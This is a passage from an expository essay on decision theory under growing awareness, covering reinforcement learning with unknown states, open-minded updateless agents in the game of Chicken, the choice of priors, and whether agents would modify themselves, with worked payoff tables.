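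Innes and Lascarides show that, with this and two other kinds of advice, the agent's behaviour eventually becomes near-optimal however little it was aware of at the start. In their experiments, it got there faster when it kept what it had learned before each discovery instead of starting again. The guarantee depends on an expert who is cooperative, never wrong and fully informed about the problem. The people who filed a Denison barb under "electric ray" were presumably cooperative, but they made a mistake, so they would not meet these conditions.

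In this scheme the expert speaks up only after the agent has made mistakes. A flag would let the agent ask first. Without an expert, the robot loses 5 by stopping at each flag. With a perfect expert, it would stop only for the 14% of flagged objects that really are new, for an average loss of 0.70 per flag. It should therefore ask whenever the loss from asking is less than about 4.30. That may well be true of one question, but the robot would have 575 questions for every 10,000 objects, and about 495 of them would be about things it already had a label for.

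### Giving a new state the average value

If the agent has nobody to ask, it may have to act in the new situation and learn from what happens. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a spacecraft that has explored much of its home planet and then finds itself somewhere else. The spacecraft keeps a table estimating how much reward it can still collect from each state it is aware of, so the table has no entry for the new place.

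Zhu and colleagues add the new state and give it the average value of the known ones. If the table has three states worth 2, 4 and 9, the new one starts at 5, and the agent then corrects this estimate from experience as usual. The average is a definite answer to the question that Karni and Vierø left to the patient's feelings, although Zhu and colleagues call it "noninformative". For the two medicines, it would set *u*\*(*x*) halfway between failure and success, at 0.5, and the patient would take the new medicine without hesitation. For the delivery robot, which has no penalty for familiar objects, it would imply no penalty for new objects either, so the robot would never stop.

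The method does come with a guarantee. An agent's regret is the total reward it loses, over *T* episodes of learning, compared with an agent that followed the best policy from the beginning. If each episode has *H* steps, and there are *S* states and *A* actions, Zhu and colleagues prove that with high probability the regret is at most of the order of

√(*H*³*SAT*) + *H*⁴*SA* + *H*²*S*√*T*

ignoring logarithmic factors. The terms that grow with *T* grow only as its square root. With four times as many episodes, they double, so the average loss per episode falls by about half and eventually approaches zero.

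The first two terms are the same as for the algorithm that Zhu and colleagues adapted, which is given all the states from the start. The third is there because the new algorithm starts out unaware. They describe the total as comparable with the best existing methods, but by their own comparison it matches the original algorithm's total only if there are at least *H* · *S* actions. In a problem with 10 steps, 100 states and 4 actions, the third term is about 16 times as large as the first.

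The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. One is that new states are rarely better than the average of the known ones, which Zhu and colleagues call the "homeland condition". They need it because the algorithm learns by optimism, deliberately overestimating the value of things it hasn't tried much so that it will try them. If a new state were much better than average, the average would be an underestimate, and the agent might never go back. For the same reason, the proof might fail if a cautious engineer set the initial value of new states to half the average.

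The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever action it takes, and that it returns to its starting point after every episode. Nothing can therefore trap or destroy it. The guarantee holds even if new states are much worse than average, because the agent will visit them, lose a limited amount and learn to avoid them. The guarantee doesn't cover a robot that could be destroyed by driving into a fallen power cable.

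Finally, the algorithm checks whether a state is already in its table, and this check is never wrong. If a detector did the checking and missed a goat, the robot would record the goat as a pedestrian, which would distort its estimate for pedestrians. Every false alarm would add a duplicate entry. At 495 false alarms in 10,000 inputs, the table would keep growing long after the robot stopped encountering anything new.

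## What does an updateless agent do when its awareness grows?

The delivery robot could change its plan whenever it learned something, but an updateless agent has committed to a policy. It therefore needs a rule for what to do when it thinks of a possibility it hadn't considered when it chose that policy. Macé and colleagues compare three such rules in a version of Chicken. One driver, Alice, chooses a policy. The other driver is a predictor who knows her exact policy and chooses his best response to it.

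An updateless Alice picks the policy σ with the highest expected utility:

U(σ) = Σ p(σ → *o*) · u(*o*)

The sum runs over outcomes *o*, such as a crash. Here u(*o*) is the value of *o* to Alice, and p(σ → *o*) is the prior probability of *o* supposing that she follows σ. The meaning of "supposing" depends on the decision theory. In evidential decision theory it means conditioning on her following σ, while in functional decision theory it means considering what would happen if her decision procedure output σ. The difference doesn't matter here, because Alice is certain how the predictor would respond to each policy.

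### A predictor who moves first

The predictor either dares (drives straight) or swerves. Alice sees his move and then makes her own. She gets 0 if he swerves and she dares, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare and crash. If both swerve, she gets somewhat less than 0.

Her best policy is to dare even if the predictor dares, because he will foresee this and swerve, and she gets 0. If her policy were to swerve once he had dared, he would dare and she would lose 1. As with Omega's coin, the best policy includes a step that would leave her worse off if she ever had to take it, since once he has dared, she loses 10 by daring and only 1 by swerving.

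Now suppose Alice's prior also includes what Macé and colleagues call a "crazy" predictor, who dares whatever her policy is, such as a driver who dares by mistake or wrongly predicts that she will swerve. They concede that such a driver may be unlikely in Chicken. A more realistic equivalent is a bargaining partner who has already committed to certain terms because he thinks they are fair.

Let *p* be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy.

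| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | He swerves: 0 | They crash: −10 | −10*p* |
| Swerve only if he dares | He dares: −1 | He dares: −1 | −1 |

Always daring is worse when −10*p* < −1, that is, when *p* > 1/10. The other two policies have Alice swerve when he swerves, and are never better than these two.

If *p* is 5%, always daring is worth −0.5, so it is the better policy. Suppose Alice follows it and the predictor dares. A normal predictor would have swerved, so this one must be crazy, and Alice would swerve if she conditioned on seeing it dare. An updateless Alice doesn't condition on it, so she dares and they crash. She accepted that risk when she chose the policy because it makes every normal predictor swerve.

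### Three histories

Macé and colleagues are interested in the case where Alice starts out unaware of the crazy type. She is aware only of the normal predictor, so she plans always to dare and is certain that he will swerve, but he dares.

Decision theorists usually describe an agent's history by what it has seen and done. Here the description must also include what Alice is aware of, which gives three possible histories:

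- *h*₁: he has swerved, and she is aware only of the normal type.
- *h*₂: he has dared, and she is aware only of the normal type.
- *h*₃: he has dared, and she is aware of both types.

By the model's assumption, seeing him dare makes her think of the crazy type, which takes her straight to *h*₃. She could have thought of something else, for instance that he swerved and she misperceived his move. The second history belongs only to her earlier picture of the game.

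A full policy now needs three actions, one for each history. The two policies that matter are "dare, dare, dare" and "dare, dare, swerve", which differ only at *h*₃. The normal predictor can predict what she would do at all three histories, including the one she hasn't yet conceived of. If she would dare at *h*₃, he swerves, and she never thinks of the crazy type. If she would swerve there, he dares, because he knows seeing him dare will take her to *h*₃.

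### Closed and open minds

A closed-minded Alice keeps to her original policy and dares at *h*₃. This makes her consistent over time, but if the predictor is crazy, she crashes because of a gap in her prior.

Closed-mindedness isn't always well defined, either. Suppose a player has committed to a move in a board game and then discovers a rule that forbids it. Her policy now gives her no guidance. Macé and colleagues don't think this is a serious problem, since she could be open-minded only in such cases, or follow the permitted policy closest to her old one. The second remedy requires a way to measure how close two policies are.

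Under *ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness* ("ex ante" means "judged from beforehand"), each time an agent's awareness grows, it first adopts the prior it now thinks it should have had at "time 0", the point from which it decided to be updateless. It then follows the policy that is best by that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done. Alice's new prior includes the crazy predictor, but she doesn't condition it on the fact that he dared.

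The theory takes as given how she sets this prior. In one deliberately unrealistic example, she gives the two types equal probability, so always daring is worth −5 and she swerves. If she thought about how evolution might produce drivers who like crashing, she might give that type a probability of 2% instead. She would then dare at *h*₃, just as a closed-minded Alice would, so being open-minded doesn't always prevent a crash.

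The third rule is *unexploitable open-minded updatelessness*. An agent that follows it revises its policy in the same way, unless the revision would let an adversary exploit the agent. In that case, only the policies that were acceptable before the discovery remain acceptable.

Here is how the three rules compare if Alice's new prior gives the crazy type a probability of 20%:

| Rule | At *h*₃ | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Expected utility by the new prior |
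|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | Dare | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Ex-ante optimal open-minded | Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unexploitable open-minded | Dare | 0 | −10 | −2 |

### Making Alice aware on purpose

The normal predictor wants Alice to worry that he is crazy. If he knows the worry would make her swerve, he dares in order to make her worry, and she gets −1 instead of 0.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if, for some prior and some type of adversary, the adversary's best policy makes the agent aware of something new, and the policies the agent then finds best do worse against that adversary than the ones it found best before.

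When *p* is above 1/10, Alice cannot be both optimal and unexploitable. At *h*₃ she can either swerve, which is optimal by her new prior but gives the normal predictor a reason to dare, or dare, which protects her from him but is not optimal. The same conflict can arise when an adversary can cause a discovery that changes the agent's mind in his favour, and the change hurts the agent when it faces him but is still best across all the possibilities.

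Macé and colleagues prefer the optimal version. With *p* at 20%, Alice loses 1 by swerving in the four cases out of five where the predictor is normal, and avoids losing 9 in the fifth. On average she gains 1. If she accepts the new prior, refusing to be exploited means giving up that gain to avoid a loss that her calculation already includes. The late discovery also leaves her no worse off than full awareness would have. If she had known about both types from the start, she would have planned to swerve, and a normal predictor would have dared.

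This is a good argument if 20% is a sensible prior. But if Alice's prior should have been 5%, swerving lowers her expected payoff by 0.5, and the whole benefit goes to drivers who are only pretending to be crazy.

### A commitment that its maker can revise

One commenter on the post objected that a revocable commitment gives up value, since throwing out the steering wheel works only because nobody can put it back. The commenter argued that if Alice is confident enough that she is moving first against a rational opponent, she should commit to daring, and being able to change her mind can only hurt her. If she suspects that she has left something out, she should account for that when she chooses a policy, and then stick to it.

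The reply was that open-minded Alice gives up nothing in expectation, judged by the prior she thinks she should have had. She should include a catch-all from the start, which might make her slower to commit. But once she thinks of the crazy type specifically, she would still have to choose between the prior of her less aware self and a new one. The critic also appealed to the principle that nobody can expect their own probabilities to rise on average, but this doesn't apply to Alice, because she has no probability for the crazy type until she thinks of it.

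So the commitment gives up value according to the old prior but not according to the new one. The critic's last point was that the actual mix of opponents is what matters. Alice may have no way of knowing that mix, but someone who designs many such agents might. Suppose 2% of drivers are crazy. Closed-minded agents would then lose an average of 0.2 per game, while open-minded agents that respond to the discovery by giving the two types equal probability would lose 1.

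Another commenter, who had written an earlier post on commitment races, thought that open-mindedness would only move the race elsewhere. If agents revise their priors when they become aware of a strange new strategy, each has a reason to adopt one first, so that its rivals will notice and give way. A threatener can use the same trick. An open-minded victim won't condition on the threat, but the threat will make it aware of a new possibility, and it may give in anyway.

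In response, a defender of the proposal argued that it gives other agents an incentive only to make you aware of things you would have wanted to know about beforehand. But an adversary can choose what to reveal. He may tell Alice about a possibility that makes her swerve but not about another that would have made her dare. This partial awareness could leave her worse off than no awareness, even if full awareness might help her. She would also be very easy to manipulate if she gave equal probability to every possibility she thought of, because anyone who could make her think of the crazy type would raise *p* to 1/2.

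A third commenter thought the question of how agents should set priors should come before the proposal, since so much depends on the answer. Macé and colleagues leave that question open, along with how to handle uncertainty about logic and mathematics and whether agents should also be open-minded about their values.

### A prior with too much in it

Alice's prior leaves something out. A prior can also include too much, and *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that an agent may need to change its prior for that reason as well. (UDT is updateless decision theory.)

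The essay starts with an updateless agent that has just paid Omega the $100. A week later Omega asks again, based on the same toss, and says it will return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week the agent would have paid on tails. Under the agent's prior, each week's deal is still worth $4,950, so the agent pays every time. After 100 weeks it has spent $10,000 for the sake of a world where the coin landed heads, even though it knows the coin landed tails.

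Demski expects readers to become uneasy as the weeks go by, and suggests that anyone who doesn't should replace the coin with a binary digit of π. Some commenters were still happy to pay. One said the case is much like a single request for a recurring payment, which seems right. Demski later agreed that the example mainly appeals to people who already share the intuition, and thought another example, Lizard World, was more persuasive.

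In Lizard World, the inhabitants value updating for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. Suppose an agent on Earth has a prior that gives probability *q* to ending up there, and that the lizards would pay *R* dollars for a policy of refusing Omega. The agent should refuse if

*q* · *R* > (1 − *q*) · 4,950

If *q* is one half, as in Demski's version, any reward above $4,950 is enough. If *q* is one in a thousand, the reward must exceed about $4.9 million. Seeing that it is on Earth doesn't change the agent's choice, because it never conditions on what it sees. An agent that did condition would disregard the lizards once it saw that it was on Earth.

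No-mega, in the opening section, caused trouble for an agent that had never thought of him, while the lizards cause trouble for an agent that has thought of them and can't stop taking them into account. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what sort of world it lives in, but a broad prior contains many worlds like the lizards'.

One commenter replied that other worlds would reward the opposite behaviour, so the effects might cancel out. Demski admitted overstating the problem but doubted that everything would cancel. Another commenter pointed out that ordinary Bayesians have a similar problem, since someone might believe in a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples, and nothing in this life would refute that belief. An updateless agent has this problem as well as the problem of worlds it can plainly see it isn't in.

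Demski describes a condition called Eventual Learning, which would limit the damage. At time *t*, the agent follows the policy that is best according to the beliefs it had at an earlier time *f*(*t*), where *f*(*t*) grows without limit. Suppose *f*(*t*) is a tenth of *t*, and the agent learns in week 1 that the coin landed tails. In week 10 it acts on its week 1 beliefs and stops paying, having lost $900. If Omega used a new coin every week, the agent would keep paying, because in week 100 it would be using its beliefs from week 10, when the week 100 coin was still in the future. The agent would also eventually drop the lizards. Demski uses the condition mainly to show how thoroughly standard updateless agents can fail to learn, and doesn't insist that every rational agent must satisfy it.

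### Which prior does the agent endorse?

The essay ends with a dialogue in which an imaginary opponent objects that any updating gives an agent a reason to modify itself. An agent that expects to update can foresee making choices that look bad given its present beliefs, so it would remove the updating if it could rewrite itself. The opponent adds that an agent has to trust its own prior, because the prior is the best description of reality it can give.

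Demski replies that a reason based on the prior is good only if the prior is good. In a thought experiment, designers know exactly what people value and can build a working updateless machine, so they only have to choose its prior. They want to use humanity's prior and have narrowed it down to two candidates, but can't tell which is right. Suppose a machine that averaged the two would cause a catastrophe, as judged by the correct prior. The designers would surely want the machine to find out which was correct and then stop giving weight to the other.

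People are in much the same position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse. Agents that start with a crude prior and can see that it is crude are in this position too. Such an agent has a reason to change its prior even if it hasn't thought of any new possibility.

Eventual Learning goes well beyond the 2023 proposal, in which Macé and colleagues let an agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of a new possibility or reflects on how priors should be set. Neither happens to the agent that pays Omega every week. It was aware of both outcomes of the coin flip from the first day, so it would go on paying unless it came to think that 50% was the wrong prior for a fair coin. Eventual Learning would make it stop, because that condition covers learning in general.

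### Bargaining between possibilities

Demski also sketches a way to limit the payments by treating the heads world and the tails world as parties to a bargain. Suppose that Omega will come only five times and that the agent has $500. The agent chooses the number of payments that maximizes the product of its final wealth in the two worlds.

| Payments | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
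|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Under this rule, the agent pays twice and then refuses. An agent that maximised its average wealth would pay all five times and end up with nothing in the tails world.

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) develops the idea for a machine that must learn what people value. In its example, designers have narrowed human values to puppies or rainbows, with equal probability, and the machine can find out which within seconds. A universe full of puppies is worth 90 to puppy-lovers, and one full of rainbows is worth 100 to rainbow-lovers. If people care only about their own world, the best policy is to find out what they want and make it, which is worth 95 on average. Always making rainbows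 is worth 50, so an updateless machine learns people's values without any special rule.

A problem arises if people also care just as much about what the machine would have done in the other world. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if people love rainbows and nothing if they love puppies, for an average of 100. Making what people want is still worth 95. An updateless machine would therefore make rainbows even after learning that everyone wanted puppies.

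Demski's bargaining remedy starts from the policy an updating machine would follow and allows only changes that don't reduce the value under either hypothesis. Among those, the machine picks the change with the highest product of the two gains. Making rainbows everywhere would cut the value under the puppy hypothesis from 90 to 0, so the remedy rules it out.

A commenter objected that if people care about both worlds equally, the machine should make rainbows, which take fewer resources to make. Demski answered that this would be right if the 50% described people's actual preferences, but not if it described their uncertainty about what they want. The method also cannot recommend any improvement when two hypotheses are exact opposites, because a gain for one is always a loss for the other, so the product of gains can never rise above zero. And the bargain leaves out any hypothesis that nobody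 has thought of, so this kind of agent would still need a rule for awareness growth.

### Would the agent leave itself alone?

In 2024, Demski answered the objection about self-modification partly by saying that nobody had proved that updateless agents would not modify themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since proved this under certain conditions. In the paper, a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is never motivated to change them, so that they repeat over time as tiles repeat across a floor.

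Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. The theorem assumes the world is fair, meaning the value of a policy depends only on the behaviour it leads to. Any policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that leads to the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because no realistic agent could settle every response in a single calculation, and one that did would have no later decisions to trust.

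Their other theorems are about an agent that chooses one response at a time, which can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button, then forgets its choice and must choose again. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it believes the probability that its other choice was red is above 2/3, it does better to press red, even though two greens would be best. Such an agent would benefit from rewriting itself, so the theorems have to assume that problems like this don't arise.

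The strongest theorem allows each self-modification to change only one response. It also requires the agent to know how good its best later action will be before it knows which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned working note, relaxes the second requirement. If the agent's estimate of that value is wrong by at most ε, the agent can expect to gain at most ε by modifying itself. Under further assumptions, this expected gain shrinks towards zero on average as the agent learns. But early errors can still be large, and a single permanent modification might do lasting harm.

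The fairness assumption is stronger than it looks. A commenter on the 2024 essay compared a person who programs an AI to take a certain action with a superintelligence that chooses the same action a thousand years later. The person's decision probably resembles those of other people, while the superintelligence's resembles those of other superintelligences, so the two may be evidence of quite different things. Demski thought a theorem would need to rule out such cases, but agreed that doing so takes a big assumption.

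None of these results covers an open-minded agent, because they all assume a fixed prior and a fixed list of possible observations. In Chicken, the original prior gives Alice a reason to close her mind. At first she is aware only of the normal predictor. Against him, a policy of never revising is worth 0, and a policy of swerving after a discovery is worth −1. If she could foresee that some discovery might make her swerve, she would want to prevent herself from reacting to it. She would keep an open mind only if she gave enough weight to the chance that the discovery would be worth acting on, and to do that she would have to be aware of her own unawareness.

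Macé and colleagues leave the general question to future work, since answering it would require a model of what an agent believes about its own later beliefs. But they expect that an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded only if open-mindedness took more computation, the agent expected it to lead to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't currently endorse, or others responded differently to the two kinds of agent. Others might respond differently because, for instance, a closed-minded policy is easier to simulate and so makes a more effective commitment. Alice's problem seems to be of this last kind.

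### When to stop updating

An updateless agent with a poor prior can sometimes do well without changing it. In an example from Demski and colleagues, Omega asks for $10 if a coin lands one way and may pay $100 if it lands the other way. The coin is biased to an unknown degree, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If Omega bases the reward on what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the best policy is to estimate the bias and pay if the probability of being asked is below 10/11. If Omega instead bases it on how often the agent would pay across all the practice tosses it might have seen, the best policy is to ignore the tosses and always pay. So the agent behaves as though it had updated on the tosses exactly when Omega's reasoning takes them into account.

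Demski and colleagues would like agents to treat the results of their own thinking in the same way. An agent that hasn't had time to work out the consequences of its beliefs may start with probabilities that are almost arbitrary, and the commitments it would have made then are a poor guide. Demski and colleagues have only conjectures about how to achieve this.

*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* argues that designers should not want a machine to be updateless from the start, even if it would never change its own design. Such a machine would make sacrifices in this world for worlds that its designers already know aren't real. The essay accepts that a sufficiently powerful agent would choose to stop updating, but only for future decisions. An agent that already knows how the coin landed has no strong reason to decide as if it didn't.

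This affects what should count as time 0. If an open-minded agent has to imagine the prior it should have had before it knew anything, it may make sacrifices for the lizards. If time 0 comes after it has learned a good deal about its world, it will have fewer strange worlds to consider and probably fewer discoveries to make. The essay therefore recommends that machines keep updating at least until they know as much as their designers. Until then, designers could prevent them from modifying themselves, or give them a prior that makes them cautious about doing so. This advice is hard to follow when rivals are racing to commit.

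## Can a flag alone justify revising an updateless policy?

Alice has just seen the other driver dare. Her policy is always to dare, and she believes he can predict it. The only kind of driver she has thought of would swerve in response, so her prior gives what she has just seen a probability of zero. Macé and colleagues skip this moment by assuming that the idea of a crazy predictor now occurs to her. If neither that idea nor any other occurs to her, she can tell that her picture of the game is wrong somewhere, but not where.

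Her surprise is then much like a detector's flag, since it marks something as strange without identifying it. It is also better evidence than most flags, because a detector flags about 5% of familiar inputs, whereas nothing in Alice's model could have produced what she saw.

Her policy does cover the situation, since it has her dare if she sees him dare. But she chose that action as a threat she never expected to carry out, not as a sensible response to a driver whose behavior she can't explain. May she change it now?

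That depends on what the surprise adds. Her prior may already have contained a catch-all for unknown drivers, or the surprise may have added one. Or she may be entitled only to look for an explanation, and to reconsider her policy if she finds one. Macé and colleagues don't discuss these cases, so the three readings and the calculations that follow are inferences from their model.

### A flag that the policy already covers

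Suppose Alice's original prior gave some probability to "a driver I haven't thought of", and she took this into account when she chose her policy. When she sees him dare, she follows that policy. Her prior already allowed for everything she has learned, so she has no reason to revise it.

A machine with a novelty detector should nearly always be in this position. Its engineers know that the detector will sometimes flag an input, so they can include an action for flags in the policy. If a delivery robot's policy has no sensible action for flags, that is a mistake by its engineers rather than a discovery by the robot.

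To plan for a flag, the agent needs some value for the catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, argue that an agent can arrive at one by fairly ordinary reasoning. They are replying to the philosopher Laurie Paul, who thinks that people cannot choose rationally whether to become parents, because they cannot know beforehand what it will be like. Steele and Stefánsson treat this as a case of expected awareness growth. A new parent may discover a kind of tiredness she had never imagined, or find that her enjoyment depends on how sociable the child is. Before deciding, she can put a column headed "??" in her table. To fill it in, she asks how someone exactly like her, but more aware, would value each outcome. If she isn't sure, she averages over the possible answers:

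*v*(*f*(??)) = Σᵢ P(*v*ᵢ) · *v*ᵢ(*f*(??))

Here *f* is an option, such as having a child, and each *v*ᵢ is a set of values she might hold once she is more aware. The formula assumes that she doesn't expect her probabilities for the columns to change.

Steele and Stefánsson suggest looking at similar past decisions for evidence about those future values. They mention a proposal by the economists Grant and Quiggin that the unexpected is always bad, but think one can be more discriminating. For instance, surprises after a change of career may be moderately good or moderately bad.

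Alice could use the same method. Suppose she has records of 50 drivers who surprised people by daring, of whom 20 kept going to the end and 30 gave way at the last moment. A better-informed Alice would then value daring at −10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest, so she should now value it at −4, compared with −1 for swerving in either case.

*Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes a simpler planner. It gives each action its own probability of producing a surprise but, like Karni and Vierø's agent, gives every surprise the same value, *v*\*. This is enough to compare a risky action with a safe one, but it doesn't help Alice decide what to do *after* the surprise, because *v*\* is the same whatever she does next. To make that decision, she needs at least two values, one for swerving and one for daring.

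Vierø showed that no plan covering future discoveries is sure to remain the best. This is consistent with following the plan when a flag is raised, because a flag that the agent planned for isn't yet a discovery. The plan may become outdated when the agent works out what caused the flag.

### A flag that adds a catch-all

Now suppose Alice's prior had no catch-all, because she had never considered that her list of drivers might be incomplete. Her surprise makes her think "there is some kind of driver I haven't thought of". Macé and colleagues define an agent's awareness state as the set of propositions it is aware of. This proposition is vague, but it is new to Alice, so by their definition her awareness has grown. An open-minded Alice should therefore set a new prior and reconsider her policy.

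Whether the proposition is new to Alice makes little practical difference. In Halpern and Rêgo's 2006 logic, every agent is automatically aware of the sentence "there is something I am unaware of", so perhaps Alice was always aware of it and gave it a probability of zero. But Macé and colleagues also want agents to be able to revise a prior when they find better principles for setting one, and giving no probability to the unforeseen is a poor principle.

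Let *q* be the probability that she should have assigned to the unknown type at time 0. Let *s* and *d* be the values of swerving and daring against that type once it has dared.

| Alice's policy | Normal predictor, probability 1 − *q* | Unknown type, probability *q* | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | *d* | *qd* |
| Swerve if he dares | −1 | *s* | *qs* − (1 − *q*) |

The second policy is better when

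*s* − *d* > (1 − *q*) / *q*

The left side is how much better it is to swerve than to dare against the unknown type. The right side is the odds that the predictor is normal. These odds matter because a normal predictor will dare if he foresees that she would swerve, which lowers her payoff by 1.

For the crazy type, *s* is −1 and *d* is −10, so the condition becomes 9 > (1 − *q*) / *q*, or *q* > 1/10, which is the threshold Macé and colleagues give. The utilities they report also imply that Alice's payoffs range from −10 to 0, so *s* − *d* is at most 10. If *q* is 1/11 or less, no view about the unknown type can justify swerving, even the view that swerving would yield 0 and daring would yield −10.

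| What Alice expects of the unknown driver | *s* | *d* | Swerve if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| He will certainly keep going | −1 | −10 | 10% |
| He is equally likely to keep going or give way | −1 | −5 | 20% |
| He will keep going in 40% of cases | −1 | −4 | 25% |
| He will certainly give way | −1 | 0 | never |

In all these rows *s* is −1, because swerving in front of a driver who has dared gives Alice the same payoff whoever he is. She should therefore swerve if *q* times the expected loss from daring is more than 1.

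The limit of 1/11 assumes that she knows the possible outcomes and is unaware only of a type of driver. If the strange vehicle might be a fuel tanker and a crash could cost her 100, she should swerve whenever *q* is above 1%. If she puts no limit on how bad an unknown outcome might be, she can justify swerving however small *q* is. Engineers who let a machine revise its policy in response to flags would therefore have to set that limit beforehand.

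An updating agent has a much easier decision because it is certain that the driver in front of it isn't normal. It no longer needs *q*, and swerves whenever *s* is greater than *d*. The open-minded Alice dares in the same position if *q* is small. This is at least as hard to accept as paying Omega, since she may be about to crash because of a calculation she has only just made.

### A supply of spare priors

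Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, describes an agent for whom a surprise is enough to trigger a new prior. He objects that the usual rule for conditioning is undefined for events with zero probability and doesn't capture people's tendency to overreact to news they considered possible but very unlikely. For example, an investor who relies on an economic model that makes a financial crisis extremely improbable might drop the model altogether when a crisis comes, instead of updating it.

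Ortoleva's agent has several candidate priors, a weight for each, and a threshold ε. She starts with the prior that has the highest weight. If that prior gave the news she receives a probability above ε, she conditions on the news as usual. Otherwise she multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability it gave to the news, switches to the prior with the highest product, and conditions that prior on the news.

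Ortoleva's threshold works much like a detector's, but the agent also needs a replacement prior ready. Ortoleva requires that, for any possible news, at least one candidate prior gave that news a positive probability. Alice has no such candidate. Engineers could supply a machine with candidates, but the machine would then have a planned response to the flag.

The model also shows how easily updating can return when an agent chooses a new prior. Suppose Alice does have three candidate priors, which differ on how many drivers are crazy, and she sees the predictor dare against her policy of always daring.

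| Share of crazy drivers | Original weight | Probability of seeing him dare | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0 |
| 5% | 8% | 5% | 0.004 |
| 50% | 2% | 50% | 0.010 |

Ortoleva's agent switches to the last prior. Even if Alice switched to it without conditioning it on what she saw, she would swerve, because the share of crazy drivers under that prior is 50%, well above her threshold of 10%. But an ordinary updateless agent would have averaged the three priors at the start, giving a share of 1.4%, and would dare. By letting the surprise select her prior, Alice uses the evidence that an updateless agent is supposed to set aside.

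Someone persuaded by *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* might not mind. The essay argues that an agent should keep learning which prior it endorses, and an event that a prior ruled out is about as strong a sign of a bad prior as possible. But the essay leaves open how to separate learning which prior is right from ordinary updating. The three priors in the table are also just three estimates of how common crazy drivers are, so it is hard to see how learning which is correct would differ from updating.

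### Looking for an explanation first

A more cautious view is that a flag alone should never change what the policy prescribes. Alice may look for an explanation, but she may revise her policy only after she has thought of a specific possibility, such as crazy drivers. She can then consider how common crazy drivers are, which is easier than estimating how common possibilities she hasn't thought of are.

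Whether Alice can search without departing from her policy depends on the situation. In Chicken, a driver who keeps going straight while she thinks is already daring, so Alice can think until the last moment she could swerve. After that, continuing to think is the same as daring. An agent that Omega asks for $100 may not be able to delay. If Omega pays out on heads only to agents that would have paid immediately, an agent that would ask for a week to think loses the $10,000, just as one that would refuse does.

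Delay therefore departs from the policy in two cases. The first is when the policy required some action during the delay, as when a robot stops although its policy was to drive on. The second is when somebody predicts the delay and responds to it. Engineers can avoid the first problem by including "stop and search" among the robot's planned actions, but then the robot is following its policy when it stops, and the flag has not changed that policy.

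The second problem can arise even if Alice has plenty of time to search. Suppose the unknown driver is in fact the crazy type, and that with probability *r* Alice thinks of this in time and swerves. A predictor who can foresee the result of her search dares exactly when the search will succeed. The expected utility of searching is then −*r* − 10*q*(1 − *r*), compared with −10*q* for always daring. Searching is better only if *q* is above 1/10, whatever the value of *r*. So Alice would still need to know *q* to decide whether a policy of searching was worthwhile.

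She may also have a reason to act before the search is over. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson describe someone choosing between a day at the beach and one at home. This person assigns 40% each to sunshine and cloud, and 20% to some other weather that she can't think of, which is in fact mist. If she is certain that her probability for the other weather will rise to 30% once she thinks of it, and that she will be just as rational and well informed as before, she should raise it to 30% now. Otherwise a bookmaker could buy a bet on the other weather from her at 20p and sell it back later at 30p.

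Steele and Stefánsson defend a similar principle for preferences. If Alice expects that a more aware version of herself would want to swerve, and she won't become more aware in time, she should want to swerve now. But this applies only if she has some idea of what she would come to think, and they accept that such principles may rarely apply. A second ago Alice had no idea that anything was missing, so she may have no expectations about what a more aware version of herself would want.

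### When a normal predictor dares too

As long as Alice always dares, a normal predictor swerves, so a driver who dares must be of an unknown type. If she switches to swerving when she gets a flag, the normal predictor foresees this and dares too. She then gets the same flag from every driver, and the probability that a driver who dares is of an unknown type is just *q*, as it was before she saw him. The flag was good evidence of an unknown type only because she wasn't going to act on it.

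This doesn't refute the condition for swerving, which already includes the 1 that she loses to each normal predictor. But it is a serious problem for an updating agent that reasons "he dared, so he can't be normal, so I should swerve". If a normal predictor can foresee that reasoning, the fact that he dared doesn't show that he isn't normal.

Engineers who rely on past records could make the same mistake. If a machine had always dared, every driver in its logs who also dared would be a real novelty. If the engineers concluded that flags were reliable and made the machine swerve whenever it raised one, most of its flags might soon come from normal drivers.

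How bad this is depends on how many drivers can predict the policy. Suppose a share *f* of normal drivers can, and dare if Alice would swerve, while the rest always swerve. Then:

P(unknown | flag) = *q* / (*q* + *f*(1 − *q*))

and swerving on flags is better than always daring when

*s* − *d* > *f* · (1 − *q*) / *q*

The table takes *q* as 5% in the middle column and *s* − *d* as 9 in the last one.

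| Normal drivers who can predict her | P(unknown, given a flag) if she swerves on flags | Swerve if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 34% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 5% | 10% |

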